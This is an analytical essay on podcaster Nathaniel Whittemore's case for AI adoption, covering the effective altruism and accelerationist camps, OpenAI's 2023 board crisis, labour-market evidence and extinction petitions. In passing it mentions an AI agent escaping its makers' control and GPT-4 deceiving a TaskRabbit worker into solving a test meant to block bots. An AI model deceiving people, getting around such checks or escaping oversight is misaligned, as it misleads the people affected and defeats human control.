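# Nathaniel Whittemore's case for AI adoption and his criticism of "doomer" arguments

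## Whittemore, his podcast and the two camps of 2023

Nathaniel Whittemore, who goes by NLW, hosts The AI Daily Brief, a daily podcast of news and analysis about artificial intelligence. He thinks public discussion of AI should lead with its benefits and economic opportunities, and that much of the talk about human extinction no longer reflects the technology that exists. Existential risk from AI, or x-risk, is the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Opponents often call people who think this risk is high "doomers", usually as a pejorative.

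Whittemore came to AI from cryptocurrency, the subject of an earlier podcast. He launched his AI show in 2023 as *The AI Breakdown* and later renamed it *The AI Daily Brief*. In its description, he promises to cover the creativity that new tools bring, the possible disruption of work, and the questions of "advanced general intelligence, alignment and x-risk". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and x-risk is existential risk, which includes human extinction. Day to day, he talks more about using AI. Of the six episodes he released between 27 August and 2 September 2026, one dealt with an AI agent that had escaped its makers' control. In the others he discussed whether a new model was worth its price, how agents and people can share a workspace, how companies can avoid depending on a single supplier, how a beginner starts coding with AI, and which new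 features to try.

Whittemore has made nearly all his arguments aloud, and they can be hard to attribute because he also reads other people's writing to his listeners. *95 Theses on AI Safety*, for example, is a reading and discussion inspired by a post on the newsletter Second Best, so a sentence quoted from the recording could be his or the newsletter's. The show's written notes are easier to attribute to him. Many state his thesis in the third person ("NLW argues"), though only in a few lines.

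### Effective altruism and effective accelerationism

The podcast began in 2023, when journalists and technologists got used to sorting opinion about AI into two camps. Each camp took its name from an online or philanthropic movement, and the two names are easy to confuse.

Effective altruism (EA) is the older movement. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* quotes EA's website, which describes a research field and a community whose members look for "the best ways to help others" and then act on what they find. Members compare causes numerically, asking how much good the same sum of money would do if spent on fighting malaria in Africa, ending factory farming or hiring teachers for a local school. Many believe that a talented graduate does more good by taking a very well-paid job and giving the money away than by working for a charity.

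Impartiality led some effective altruists from malaria to AI. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in an essay written in 1971 that a child on the far side of the world has the same claim on a person's help as a child close by. Later effective altruists extended this reasoning to people who will live a century from now, a view called longtermism. If future people count too, extinction is far worse than other disasters because it also prevents everyone who would have lived afterwards from existing. Even a small reduction in its probability can then outweigh a large and certain benefit today. Some effective altruists concluded that advanced AI was among the most likely causes of extinction. EA became a large early funder of the AI safety movement, the researchers, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Most of them wanted slower development, and progress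 on alignment before anyone built a system too capable to correct.

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, started as a joke at the expense of effective altruism (EA). One of its founders, who posted under the name Beff, described its origin in an online audio conversation in early 2023, roughly transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. A handful of friends were talking late at night on Twitter about the meaning of life, and they bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety people. "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," Beff recalled. Another founder, bayeslord, said he was somewhat surprised by how fast the label spread. He thought it spread partly because they had kept the doctrine short, which gave critics little to attack.

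The joke had a serious argument behind it. Beff saw markets as a kind of evolution, in which many companies try many things, each follows the rewards it can see locally, and the whole system adapts without anyone steering it. He thought that more variety made the system adapt faster, and that regulation removed variety, making the system slower and easier to control. He therefore treated wanting to slow AI down and wanting to control it as the same thing. Bayeslord added that nobody can write rules that will steer something so complex over the long term. He had also read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as recommending worldwide surveillance and world government, and he feared that wealthy people close to EA were gaining the influence to bring them about.

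For AI, e/acc therefore favored releasing the models, ending restrictions on their output, and letting competition determine the results. Beff conceded that more variety increased the potential for harm as well as for gain. The disagreement with EA centered on that harm. Trial and error works well when the people who make an error survive to try again, but the effective altruists were worried about an error that nobody would survive. Beff's evolutionary argument addresses that worry only if one already believes such an error is very unlikely.

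Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave a plainer version in the same conversation. He said that society's problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, not too much change, and that slow growth leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been and turns politics into a fight over how to divide a fixed amount. He proposed to "slam the throttle forward as hard as possible", and when he asked whether that was e/acc, Beff replied, "Nailed it."

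Andreessen then published two long essays that served as the camp's public statement. Andreessen and Casado (2023) discussed the first, a piece of nearly 7,000 words from June 2023, in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, and argued that free markets should decide the future of AI and that AI would not destroy the world. The second, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, followed in October. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) presented it in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* as a reply to the prevailing pessimism about technology. In the manifesto, whose tone was harsher than that description suggests, Andreessen counted "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the terms of a demoralisation campaign against technology, and listed the precautionary principle among his enemies.

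### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A month later the two camps seemed to clash inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that owned OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of EA, the board said Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors did not elaborate. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in solidarity, and more than 700 of its 770 employees threatened to do the same. Within days Altman was set to return, and OpenAI was preparing to replace members of the board.

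Without a fuller explanation, commentators supplied their own, and they had some facts to draw on. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* listed the people who had sat on the board. Altman, Brockman and the scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The three independent members were Adam D'Angelo, who had co-founded the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner. Toner and McCauley had both worked in the EA movement. Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, a prominent director with commercial interests, had left in March, so the balance had already moved away from business. Altman also had a reputation for releasing products that others thought unready. Together, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, these facts made it easy to see the firing as a safety faction removing an accelerationist.

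The facts do not fully support that reading. Two of the six directors could not have dismissed Altman by themselves, so at least some of the votes came from people without the EA background on which the story depends. The board complained about Altman's honesty. It may also have been concerned about safety, since directors who cannot trust what a chief executive tells them cannot supervise the safety of his products, but that concern is different from a clash of philosophies. Even the University of Edinburgh's *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’* reported the safety motive only as something that people had suggested.

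The press also applied the labels loosely. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) described one school of thought that included many effective altruists as well as Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had left Google to warn about superintelligent machines. It contrasted them with a school led by Meta's Yann LeCun, whose members were often called "accelerationists". Hinton and LeCun, both veterans of neural network research, disagreed about what such systems can do and how easily people will control them, and their disagreement didn't depend on EA or e/acc.

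### What the camps had in common

The writer Molly White made the best-known case against the whole framing in *Effective obfuscation*, published in the aftermath of the OpenAI affair. She argued that both movements assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, would arrive soon. In her view, people focused on the end of the world or a cure for every disease have little attention left for badly paid data labelers, biased algorithms, or artists losing their rights, which suits the companies that profit from AI. She added that followers of each philosophy could use it to justify almost anything they already wanted to do, and that doing so tended to make them rich. Her examples were Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced crypto billionaire who had been EA's most famous donor, and Andreessen, who owned three mansions in Malibu.

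The Edinburgh article, which first appeared in The Scotsman on 22 November 2023, made the same point about AGI and described a third position. Its author doubted that AGI was anywhere near and called existential risk "largely a bugbear and a distraction", but still believed in AI's promise if people developed and governed it responsibly. The author argued that regulators should address existing harms: the distress of gig workers who screen a model's output, persistent bias, and the models' water use and carbon emissions.

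White's charge about money explains why an idea might appeal to rich people, but it has no bearing on whether the idea is true, and she granted that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly. Thousands of people had signed a letter that spring asking for a pause, which contradicts her implication that everyone who feared AI wanted to build it anyway. Her point about AGI is better, at least for EA and for e/acc's founders. It fits Andreessen less well, because his complaint about stagnation would stand even if AI turned out to be a useful but ordinary technology. White also defined AGI as a "truly sentient" being, but neither side's argument requires sentience, since a system could be dangerous or cure diseases without feeling anything.

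She was plainly right that there were "far more than two sides to this story". People such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, whom she named, had spent years working on the ethics of machine learning and belonged to neither camp.

### Whittemore's coverage in 2023

Whittemore was making an episode almost every day during this period. The podcast directory podm8 lists twenty between 13 October and 1 November 2023, eight of them with titles about safety or regulation. He discussed the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October. Over the next two weeks he covered a call for an international panel on AI safety, OpenAI's new team for catastrophic risks, and a paper on managing AI risks by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field. On 23 October he asked "Can We Have AI Progress and AI Safety at the Same Time?" The day after Altman's dismissal he released an emergency episode, AI Breakdown's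 *Sam Altman Fired from OpenAI* (2023).

These titles show that he gave both camps airtime and treated safety as serious news, but they don't show what he thought of either camp. The closest thing to a clue is the 23 October question, which presents progress and safety as two goods that might be compatible. A convinced partisan of either side would have been less likely to ask it, though Whittemore may have intended to answer no.

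### From two camps to many critics

In his episode of 24 February 2026, Whittemore drew much finer distinctions than before. He divided AI's critics into several groups, including safety advocates, capability sceptics (people who think AI is much less able than its makers say), advocates for artists, people worried about children, and opponents of big technology companies. He observed that the safety advocates agree with the accelerationists about how powerful AI is. He said the capability sceptics frustrate him most.

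His observation about the safety advocates is close to White's, but he draws a different lesson. White thought the shared belief in very powerful AI discredited both camps. Whittemore shares that belief, at least enough to be more impatient with people who deny it than with people who fear the consequences. The old picture treated how powerful AI is and whether its arrival is good news as one question. Safety advocates and accelerationists disagree only about whether it is good news, while capability sceptics reject the belief they share. Other critics need no position on AI's power. An illustrator whose drawings were used to train a model without permission has the same complaint however powerful the model becomes.

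The sceptics annoy him most, probably because his programme teaches people to use AI. It can accommodate a listener who finds the tools alarming, but it has little to offer one who is sure that they do not work.

Only the subjects Whittemore covered in autumn 2023 and the half a dozen groups he set out in February 2026 are documented. He may have started with two camps and changed his mind, or he may have had the finer distinctions in mind from the start. The politics of AI did change in between. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and at the Paris summit the following month governments talked more about investment than about catastrophe. Any of these events might have persuaded an observer that the 2023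 labels no longer fit, but it would be a guess to say that one of them persuaded Whittemore.

Others also noticed that the critics had multiplied. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported in 2026 that popular hostility to AI was "having a moment", though not in the way the traditional safety community might have hoped. Its leading example was a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on data centres. Voters who object to a nearby data centre may never have heard of EA or e/acc.

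The meaning of "doom" had also changed. In 2023 it nearly always meant extinction. When Whittemore asked in May 2026 "Is AI Doom Going Out of Style?", the evidence in his notes was the columnist Ezra Klein's case against an AI "job apocalypse", strong earnings at the software company Atlassian, and Altman's shift from talking about replacing workers to talking about augmenting them. All of this concerned jobs and business, and has no direct bearing on whether a future system might escape human control. A remark Whittemore made about "doom" in 2026 therefore doesn't necessarily express a view about existential risk.

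## The case for leading with benefits and opportunity

Whittemore makes his case for AI adoption in pieces across many episodes. He argues that AI will change life for nearly everyone, that people will judge it by what it does for them, and that they learn more about that by using it than by listening to predictions. In his view, anyone who wants the public to accept AI should therefore show concrete benefits first.

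He stated the first step outright in The AI Daily Brief's *Why AI Actually Won't Take Your Job* (22 March 2026), saying he knew almost nobody who doubted that AI would change almost every job. He used the second step to explain the political backlash in The AI Daily Brief's *Where the Economy Thrives After AI* (April 2026). People are "doing the math", he said, and if the change looks obviously bad they see no reason to allow it.

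The third step is partly a reconstruction. He comes closest to a general claim about learning in The AI Daily Brief's *Beating the AI Doom Cycle* (2026), where he remarks that most people who have used a modern model no longer dismiss AI. He also cites his own experience, saying that more than 90% of what he does with AI is work he could not do before, including several projects beyond the podcast. People can learn what a tool does today by using it, but they learn little about what will happen to wages once every competitor has it. Heavy use doesn't reliably make people hopeful either. In September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that most people found AI only modestly useful, while many who built it or used it obsessively feared it could severely damage or destroy humanity.

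Whittemore ends his argument by comparing AI companies' messaging with television advertisements for medicines. A typical advertisement spends 45 or 50 of its 60 seconds on the better life the drug makes possible, and the rest on side effects. AI companies, he said in April, do the reverse: they describe at length how bad society will get and add a vague word about benefits. The comparison illustrates his point about emphasis, but it leaves out why viewers might accept drug advertisements that put benefits first. In the United States, a regulator reviews trials of a drug before anyone may sell it, and the law requires advertisers to disclose its main risks. Nobody has run a comparable trial of AI's effect on employment, so viewers of an AI advertisement have little to rely on besides the company's word.

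In July he added a reason beyond public relations. He argued in The AI Daily Brief's *Why AI Hasn't Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic* (2026) that the story people tell about AI affects what managers do with it. Executives come under pressure to halve their staff if investors and commentators all expect it, whereas more will try new products and services if those are expected instead. That is plausible, but it makes his optimism partly a recommendation, which employers may not follow. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, whose paper he quoted in an episode on "pro-worker AI", thought AI's potential as a collaborator was "currently underexploited".

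### Why he expects more jobs

In The AI Daily Brief's *AI Optimism vs. AI Pessimism* (2026), Whittemore called AI "a job changer but a net job unlocker". He says his fullest argument for this is in "The New Jobs AI Will Create", a weekend episode from about the end of May 2026. He wrote in its description that the debate had focused for years on which roles would disappear, when the more important question was what becomes possible as AI expands the amount of useful work. In July, he summarised his reasoning that AI frees time and money, which people spend where demand is elastic, meaning that they buy much more when the price falls. His usual example is health care, where he thinks people use a tiny part of the preventive care and monitoring they would want if it cost less.

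Employment in a service depends on how much of it people buy and how much human labour each unit takes. If AI halves the staff time behind a medical check-up, the number of jobs rises only if people buy more than twice as many check-ups. The economist Alex Imas, whom Whittemore often cites, named the same two conditions: how strongly consumer demand responds, and how many of a job's tasks AI can do.

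Whittemore read much of Imas's essay *What Will Be Scarce?* aloud in April. Imas starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap and people could eat only so much of it, so they spent their rising incomes on other things. Imas cites a 2021 paper by Diego Comin and colleagues, who attributed over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Imas expects AI to shift spending in the same way towards a "relational sector" of nurses, teachers, therapists, hospitality workers and others whose human presence is part of what the customer pays for. In an experiment he ran with a colleague, people bidding for art prints valued a human-made print 44% more if it was the only copy, but a print made with AI only 21% more.

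Imas cautioned that workers' share of total income could still fall, and that poorer countries, which make commodities for rich ones, might fare worse. The move away from farm work also took generations, and an accountant who loses a job cannot wait that long for demand for nurses to grow.

Timing is central to the best-known opposing scenario, CitriniResearch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, which Whittemore responded to in an episode on 1 March 2026. It is written as an investment memo from June 2028, looking back on a crash that happened because AI worked. A summary by Askwho Casts AI describes feedback loops in white-collar employment, corporate spending, consumer demand and credit. Roughly, companies replace well-paid staff, the staff stop spending, and falling sales push companies to cut again. The firm called it "a scenario, not a prediction", and the probability given in Odd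 Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026) was 10–15%.

Three weeks after that episode, Whittemore described human beings as "voracious, ever-expanding demand machines". He may be right about what people want, but demand creates jobs only if somebody can pay, and the people in the scenario have lost their salaries. His better reply is that competition will eventually favor companies that choose "opportunity AI", doing far more with the same people, over those that choose "efficiency AI", doing the same work with fewer. He expects a phase of efficiency AI first. The loop never starts if enough companies choose opportunity AI early, but if most cut staff first, the scenario's warning has merit even if Whittemore is right about the long run.

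He had other reasons to doubt a jobs collapse. Companies may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In a Resume.org survey of a thousand hiring managers, nearly 60% said they emphasised AI's role in layoffs because it sounded better than money trouble, and only 9% said AI had fully replaced any roles. AI's success at coding, where a program can be checked as right or wrong, may not carry over to messier office work. People also want to deal with other people. When he was stuck in Brazil on a 55-hour journey home, he looked for a human at every critical point because he hoped to talk his way around the rules.

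His weakest argument is that society would reorganise if unemployment reached 20% or 30%, because it could not keep punishing people who have no jobs. In the same episode he called the field "bereft of ideas" on retraining and said the White House's proposals were no answer. If governments cannot design a decent retraining course, it is hard to see why they would manage to create a new social contract in time.

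Whittemore expects the transition to be "extremely painful, disruptive, and somewhat protracted". He thought pressure on wages was a more important question in the short and medium term than outright replacement. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining jobs in their field or take worse-paid ones elsewhere. His forecast is hard to test because he didn't say how many years the transition would last. A rise in unemployment could mean either that he is wrong or that the painful period he predicted has begun.

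### The AI doom cycle

In May he described the AI doom cycle, five stages through which he thinks people arrive at a view like his. "Doom" here refers much more to mass job loss and being shut out of the new wealth than to extinction.

The cycle begins with scepticism and disbelief. Whittemore thinks few people remain at this stage, and that those who do either have an outdated idea of the technology or have made scepticism their professional brand. He calls the next stage "AI psychosis", meaning the peak of conviction that AI changes everything, though the phrase usually refers to delusions linked to chatbot use. His example is Ken Griffin, chief executive of the investment firm Citadel, who in January called the AI-generated stock research his team had tested "all garbage". By May, Griffin was reporting productivity gains of 15–25% on work that people with master's degrees and doctorates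 in finance used to do. He had gone home "fairly depressed" at what this would do to society.

That mood leads into "doom desperation", where Whittemore placed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecasts of 10% unemployment overall and 50% in entry-level white-collar roles. He also included a viral post about San Francisco, where about 10,000 people at the frontier labs and the chipmaker Nvidia had become very rich while everyone else wondered if they had missed their chance.

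Next comes "real-world recalibration," in which people look at what is happening, including what confirms their fears. Meta, for example, was laying off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff. Companies were also discovering that AI is expensive. An Nvidia vice president said computing cost his team far more than its employees did. At that price, replacing people saves less than the forecasts assume.

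Whittemore calls the last stage "enlightened anxietment", a blend of anxiety and excitement. He argues that this view is more practical because treating mass unemployment as certain limits the policy debate to universal basic income or nothing, whereas expecting uneven disruption allows for specific measures. One he thought worth discussing was the investor Mark Cuban's proposal to tax AI providers up to 50 cents per million tokens (the small units of text that models process), which Cuban estimated could raise up to $10 billion a year.

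Griffin's change of heart fits the second and third stages well, but one financier cannot show that people generally move through five stages in this order. The order matters because Whittemore's own outlook comes last. Under this scheme, someone who has studied the evidence and still expects mass unemployment counts as stuck in stage three, though they may have a better forecast.

### What the labour figures show

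In April Whittemore said that people predicting unemployment of 15% to 50% were "just straight up wrong". No one can justify that much confidence. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reviewed the debate and found that forecasts diverge sharply because they depend on many unknowns, including how fast AI improves, how quickly firms adopt it and what it costs. By July Whittemore was more careful, and said it was "not hard to draw scenarios" in which AI has a big effect on jobs.

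So far the headline figures have supported Whittemore's case. The AI Daily Brief's *Is AI Doom Going Out of Style?* (2026) listed American unemployment of 4.3%, close to what the Federal Reserve considers full employment. Advertised jobs in software engineering, the occupation AI has changed most, had risen 18% from their low in May 2025, though not every advertisement leads to a hire. The list also included 640,000 jobs that AI had created between 2023 and 2025, according to LinkedIn data, but showing a net gain would also require a count of the jobs lost.

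In July, Whittemore relied on Imas, by then director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, for evidence about young people. Imas had reported that the unemployment rate for people aged 20 to 24 was "effectively unchanged since the AI boom began", without giving the rate. He had asked technologists and economists who once predicted large job losses whether this surprised them, and most said yes. In May, Whittemore had passed on a more optimistic figure from the investor Anthony Pompliano: unemployment among college graduates of the same age had fallen from nearly 9% to almost 5%. Pompliano counted only graduates, so both claims can be true, but with a rate that moves so much, the trend looks very different depending on the starting date.

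An unemployment rate can also miss the damage people fear most. It counts only people who have no job and are looking for one, so it leaves out a graduate who trained as a programmer but now serves coffee, and one who has stopped looking for work and gone back to university. The rate for a whole age group mixes occupations that AI affects heavily with those it barely affects.

Payroll records avoid much of this problem because they show how many young people work in each occupation. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and his colleagues used such records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* and found signs of displacement among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. In July, Whittemore read his listeners an essay by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics. McCrory found no unexpected rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate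 with Claude, Anthropic's model. He did find "suggestive evidence" that hiring of young workers into highly exposed roles had weakened over the past year or so, which he considered consistent with the Stanford paper.

McCrory doubted that AI was the cause. Interest rates had risen quickly, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and trade policy was unpredictable, so employers were neither hiring nor firing much, which hurts newcomers most. Comparing young workers in jobs exposed to AI with young workers elsewhere can help separate the explanations, since a general slowdown should hit both groups. The comparison is imperfect, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and may have cut back for reasons unrelated to AI.

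Whittemore has also reported weakness in the labour market. In March he quoted Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, as saying that private employers were creating effectively no net new jobs once the figures were corrected for overcounting. Another episode of The AI Daily Brief covered research on who could cope with losing a job to AI. The research found that highly exposed workers were on average well equipped to change jobs, but that 6.1 million of them had a low capacity to adapt.

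These people can suffer badly without moving the national unemployment rate much. In *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, Casey Newton interviewed Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work. She was frustrated that the debate swings between an apocalypse and "nothing to see here", and she calls the ground between them the "messy middle". Whittemore talks of a painful transition, which puts him closer to that middle than some of his episode titles suggest. The figures up to summer 2026 support his claim that mass unemployment had not arrived, but they do not yet show that AI creates more jobs than it removes.

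### Acknowledging worries and advertising fear

In February 2026 Whittemore said AI's leaders had done a poor job of acknowledging people's real concerns. He cited YouGov polling in which 58% of respondents did not trust AI and 35% did. In July he attacked Anthropic for what looks like an attempt to acknowledge such concerns.

Anthropic's advertisement opened with a burning building, gravestones, mass surveillance and people who had lost their jobs. It then turned to more hopeful questions, such as whether AI could help people build connections in their community. Whittemore called the ad "spectacularly tone deaf". He thought it showed the industry's old "fetish" for acknowledging risks "rather than just selling the positive vision", and predicted that most viewers would not get past the first few seconds.

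The two positions are mostly compatible. A person worried about a job or an electricity bill wants to know what will happen and who will pay, and a picture of a gravestone doesn't answer either question. Whittemore's notes from May describe a better approach. A leader of Pennsylvania's building unions had urged communities facing a new data centre to ask for things they needed, such as school funding. Whittemore thought technology companies could offer such benefits for a small fraction of a project's cost, and blamed them for letting opposition grow so strong. A company that makes such an offer takes the complaint seriously and gives people something in return.

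Taken literally, though, "just selling the positive vision" contradicts what he said in February. He did not apply it strictly either, because ten days after criticising Anthropic he welcomed a Meta advertisement that also began with "slightly dystopian imagery, although not burning buildings", on the grounds that it at least tried to tell a positive story. His real objection seems to be that Anthropic's images were too frightening and lasted too long. That is a reasonable judgement about advertising, but he gave no viewing figures for either film.

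That spring's graduation speeches, which he discussed in May, suggest that the order of good and bad news may matter less than he thinks. Students at the University of Central Florida booed Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive, for calling AI "the next industrial revolution". At the University of Arizona, students jeered the former Google chief Eric Schmidt even as he admitted that the industry had failed young people over social media. Neither optimism nor an admission of fault won these audiences over. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told graduates of Carnegie Mellon that AI would amplify their work, and nobody booed. In his notes, Whittemore credits Huang's message of agency, but Carnegie Mellon is a leading computer science school, and its graduates had better reasons than most to expect a share of the gains.

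### His business interests

Whittemore earns money when people adopt AI. He is the founder and chief executive of Superintelligent, which his biography on the podcast Modern CTO describes as a platform for learning useful AI quickly, with hundreds of video tutorials. Superintelligent sponsored his own show in April. Other sponsors in 2026 included the consultancy KPMG, the coding company Blitzy, and Robots & Pencils, which builds AI systems for businesses. Listeners can pay $2.99 a month to avoid the advertisements. He also offers free training programmes, which listeners sign up for with an account on his site.

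A listener who decides that AI is useless or dangerous is unlikely to buy what Whittemore sells, so he has a reason to look harder for good news than for bad. His list of job figures in May was almost entirely favourable. Yet in the same notes he called a few market signals and one newspaper column "a thin foundation" for declaring that the public mood had changed, and he has also reported layoffs and weak hiring. His commercial interest doesn't only favour optimism, since people also pay for training because they are afraid of falling behind.

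Whittemore uses this kind of argument against others. In May he called the people building AI "structurally unreliable narrators" on jobs, because their companies were preparing to sell shares and they were not economists. He also has a financial stake and is not an economist. It is also easy to find motives for opposite messages. When Amodei warned of mass unemployment, a commentator Whittemore quoted said the warnings helped Anthropic raise money. When Amodei and Altman softened their warnings, Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) pointed out that both companies were rumoured to be about to go public. Even the economists Whittemore relies on most, Imas and McCrory, work for frontier labs. Payroll records like those Brynjolfsson's team used are a better test of the jobs claim than anyone's motives.

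## His criticism of extinction warnings, and the replies

In an episode of The AI Daily Brief on 14 July 2026, Whittemore reviewed three years of open letters and scenarios and raised several objections to extinction warnings. He complained that people who warn of catastrophe start the conversation from a place "completely unmoored from reality", and he thought this helped no one. He did not, however, call catastrophe impossible.

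### The pause letter

His main example was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. Other AI development could continue.

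Whittemore thinks the letter didn't resonate much because the risks it described were so far beyond what GPT-4 could do. He is right that GPT-4 did not threaten human control of civilisation. But the signatories also asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and neither worry was far-fetched in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, added examples from existing systems in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model meant to design medicines could design novel biochemical weapons. OpenAI had documented how GPT-4 could trick a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to block bots.

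One reply, which doesn't depend on GPT-4, is that preparation has to come before the danger. The letter concerned GPT-4's successors. Writing safety protocols, training auditors and setting up a regulator takes years, and the letter's organisers admitted that the work they listed would take longer than six months. If that work begins only once a dangerous system exists, it will finish too late. Their precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had halted some experiments because they thought these might be hazardous, and at Asilomar they agreed on rules for resuming the research safely.

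This is a good argument for preparing early, but it doesn't show that March 2023 was the right moment or that a halt was the right means. Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* that Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the letter, although he thought companies should not scale up further until they understood whether they could control the result. He had recently cut his estimate for the arrival of general-purpose AI from 20–50 years to 20 years or less. Someone with that estimate could reasonably want years of preparation without thinking the next six months were especially important.

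Critics who wanted existing harms dealt with first, like the Edinburgh article's author, also relied on the danger being far off. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responded to a later statement about extinction by arguing that most signatories probably thought runaway AI needed a scientific advance nobody could foresee. But how far off the danger is matters only relative to how long it takes to prepare, and in 2023 nobody knew either.

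### Who signed

Discussing the pause letter and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles that unions, religious groups and campaigners issued in March, Whittemore said that the Nobel laureates on such petitions are "usually basically just Geoffrey Hinton", and that the AI experts are typically internet bloggers who have made careers out of turning science fiction into prophecy. Other such statements include the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023), a single sentence about extinction, and the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names four laureates besides Hinton who backed that call.

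| Statement | What the signatories wanted | Did Hinton sign? | Other Nobel laureates include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months on training beyond GPT-4 | No | John Hopfield, Daron Acemoglu (both won in 2024) |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing extinction risk as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Yes (won in 2024) | Demis Hassabis (won in 2024) |
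| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Yes | Acemoglu, Frank Wilczek, John Mather, Beatrice Fihn |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles, from child protection to an off-switch | Not among the listed endorsers | Acemoglu, Fihn |

Whittemore's claim about Hinton is therefore wrong for both petitions he was discussing. (Fihn led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 peace prize.) His claim about bloggers is also weak, because Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, signed all four statements. Whittemore also told listeners that the declaration would limit the building of data centres, but its text contains no such limit.

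His claim that the petitions lacked support within the industry was stronger, though it fits some petitions better than others. A few DeepMind scientists signed the pause letter. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI signed the extinction statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* listed researchers from those three companies and Meta among the signatories of the superintelligence statement, but not the companies' chief executives. Three of them had signed the extinction statement, which required nothing of them, but this one called for a ban on what they were trying to build.

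Several of the people Whittemore treated as reasonable voices in July had signed the extinction statement: Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. A signature proves only that someone accepted the text, and the pause letter's organisers conceded that not all their signatories fully agreed with them. Pranksters had also added false names to that letter before its launch. Still, these lists are strong evidence that many people in the profession worried about extinction.

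Whittemore also dislikes the open letter by experts as a format. He thinks it is badly out of step with the public mood, and that most people find a closed-door meeting of experts who oppose something almost as alarming as one of experts who support it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* made the related argument that the field might need a broader base to get what it wants. The declaration was an attempt to build one, with backing from teachers' and actors' unions, evangelical leaders, Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) gave 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements and found large majorities for the declaration's ideas. The institute helped organise the declaration, and its poll can't settle whether letters work, since people may agree with every principle without any of them affecting how they vote.

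### The economists' statement

Whittemore was much kinder to *We Must Act*, a statement on AI and the economy that Brynjolfsson organised. Sixteen Nobel laureates and some 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, according to the notes for The AI Daily Brief. They said that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards possible. They concluded that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

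Whittemore read the text aloud and paused at "may" and "could" to praise their humility. He liked that the signatories asked for a discussion of what to do rather than listing measures. His reading slightly understates the third point, which calls for building "guardrails" as well as studying the problem, though the statement doesn't specify which guardrails.

*We Must Act* is also an open letter by experts, so his objection must be to the content of the other letters. But that content differs less from *We Must Act* than he suggests. The 2023 extinction statement gives no date or probability and proposes no policy, and Brynjolfsson signed both it and *We Must Act*. Even the pause letter's organisers wrote that they might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost any task. The economists' advantage is instead that they can already measure jobs and wages, whereas nobody can measure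 the distance to superintelligence in the same way.

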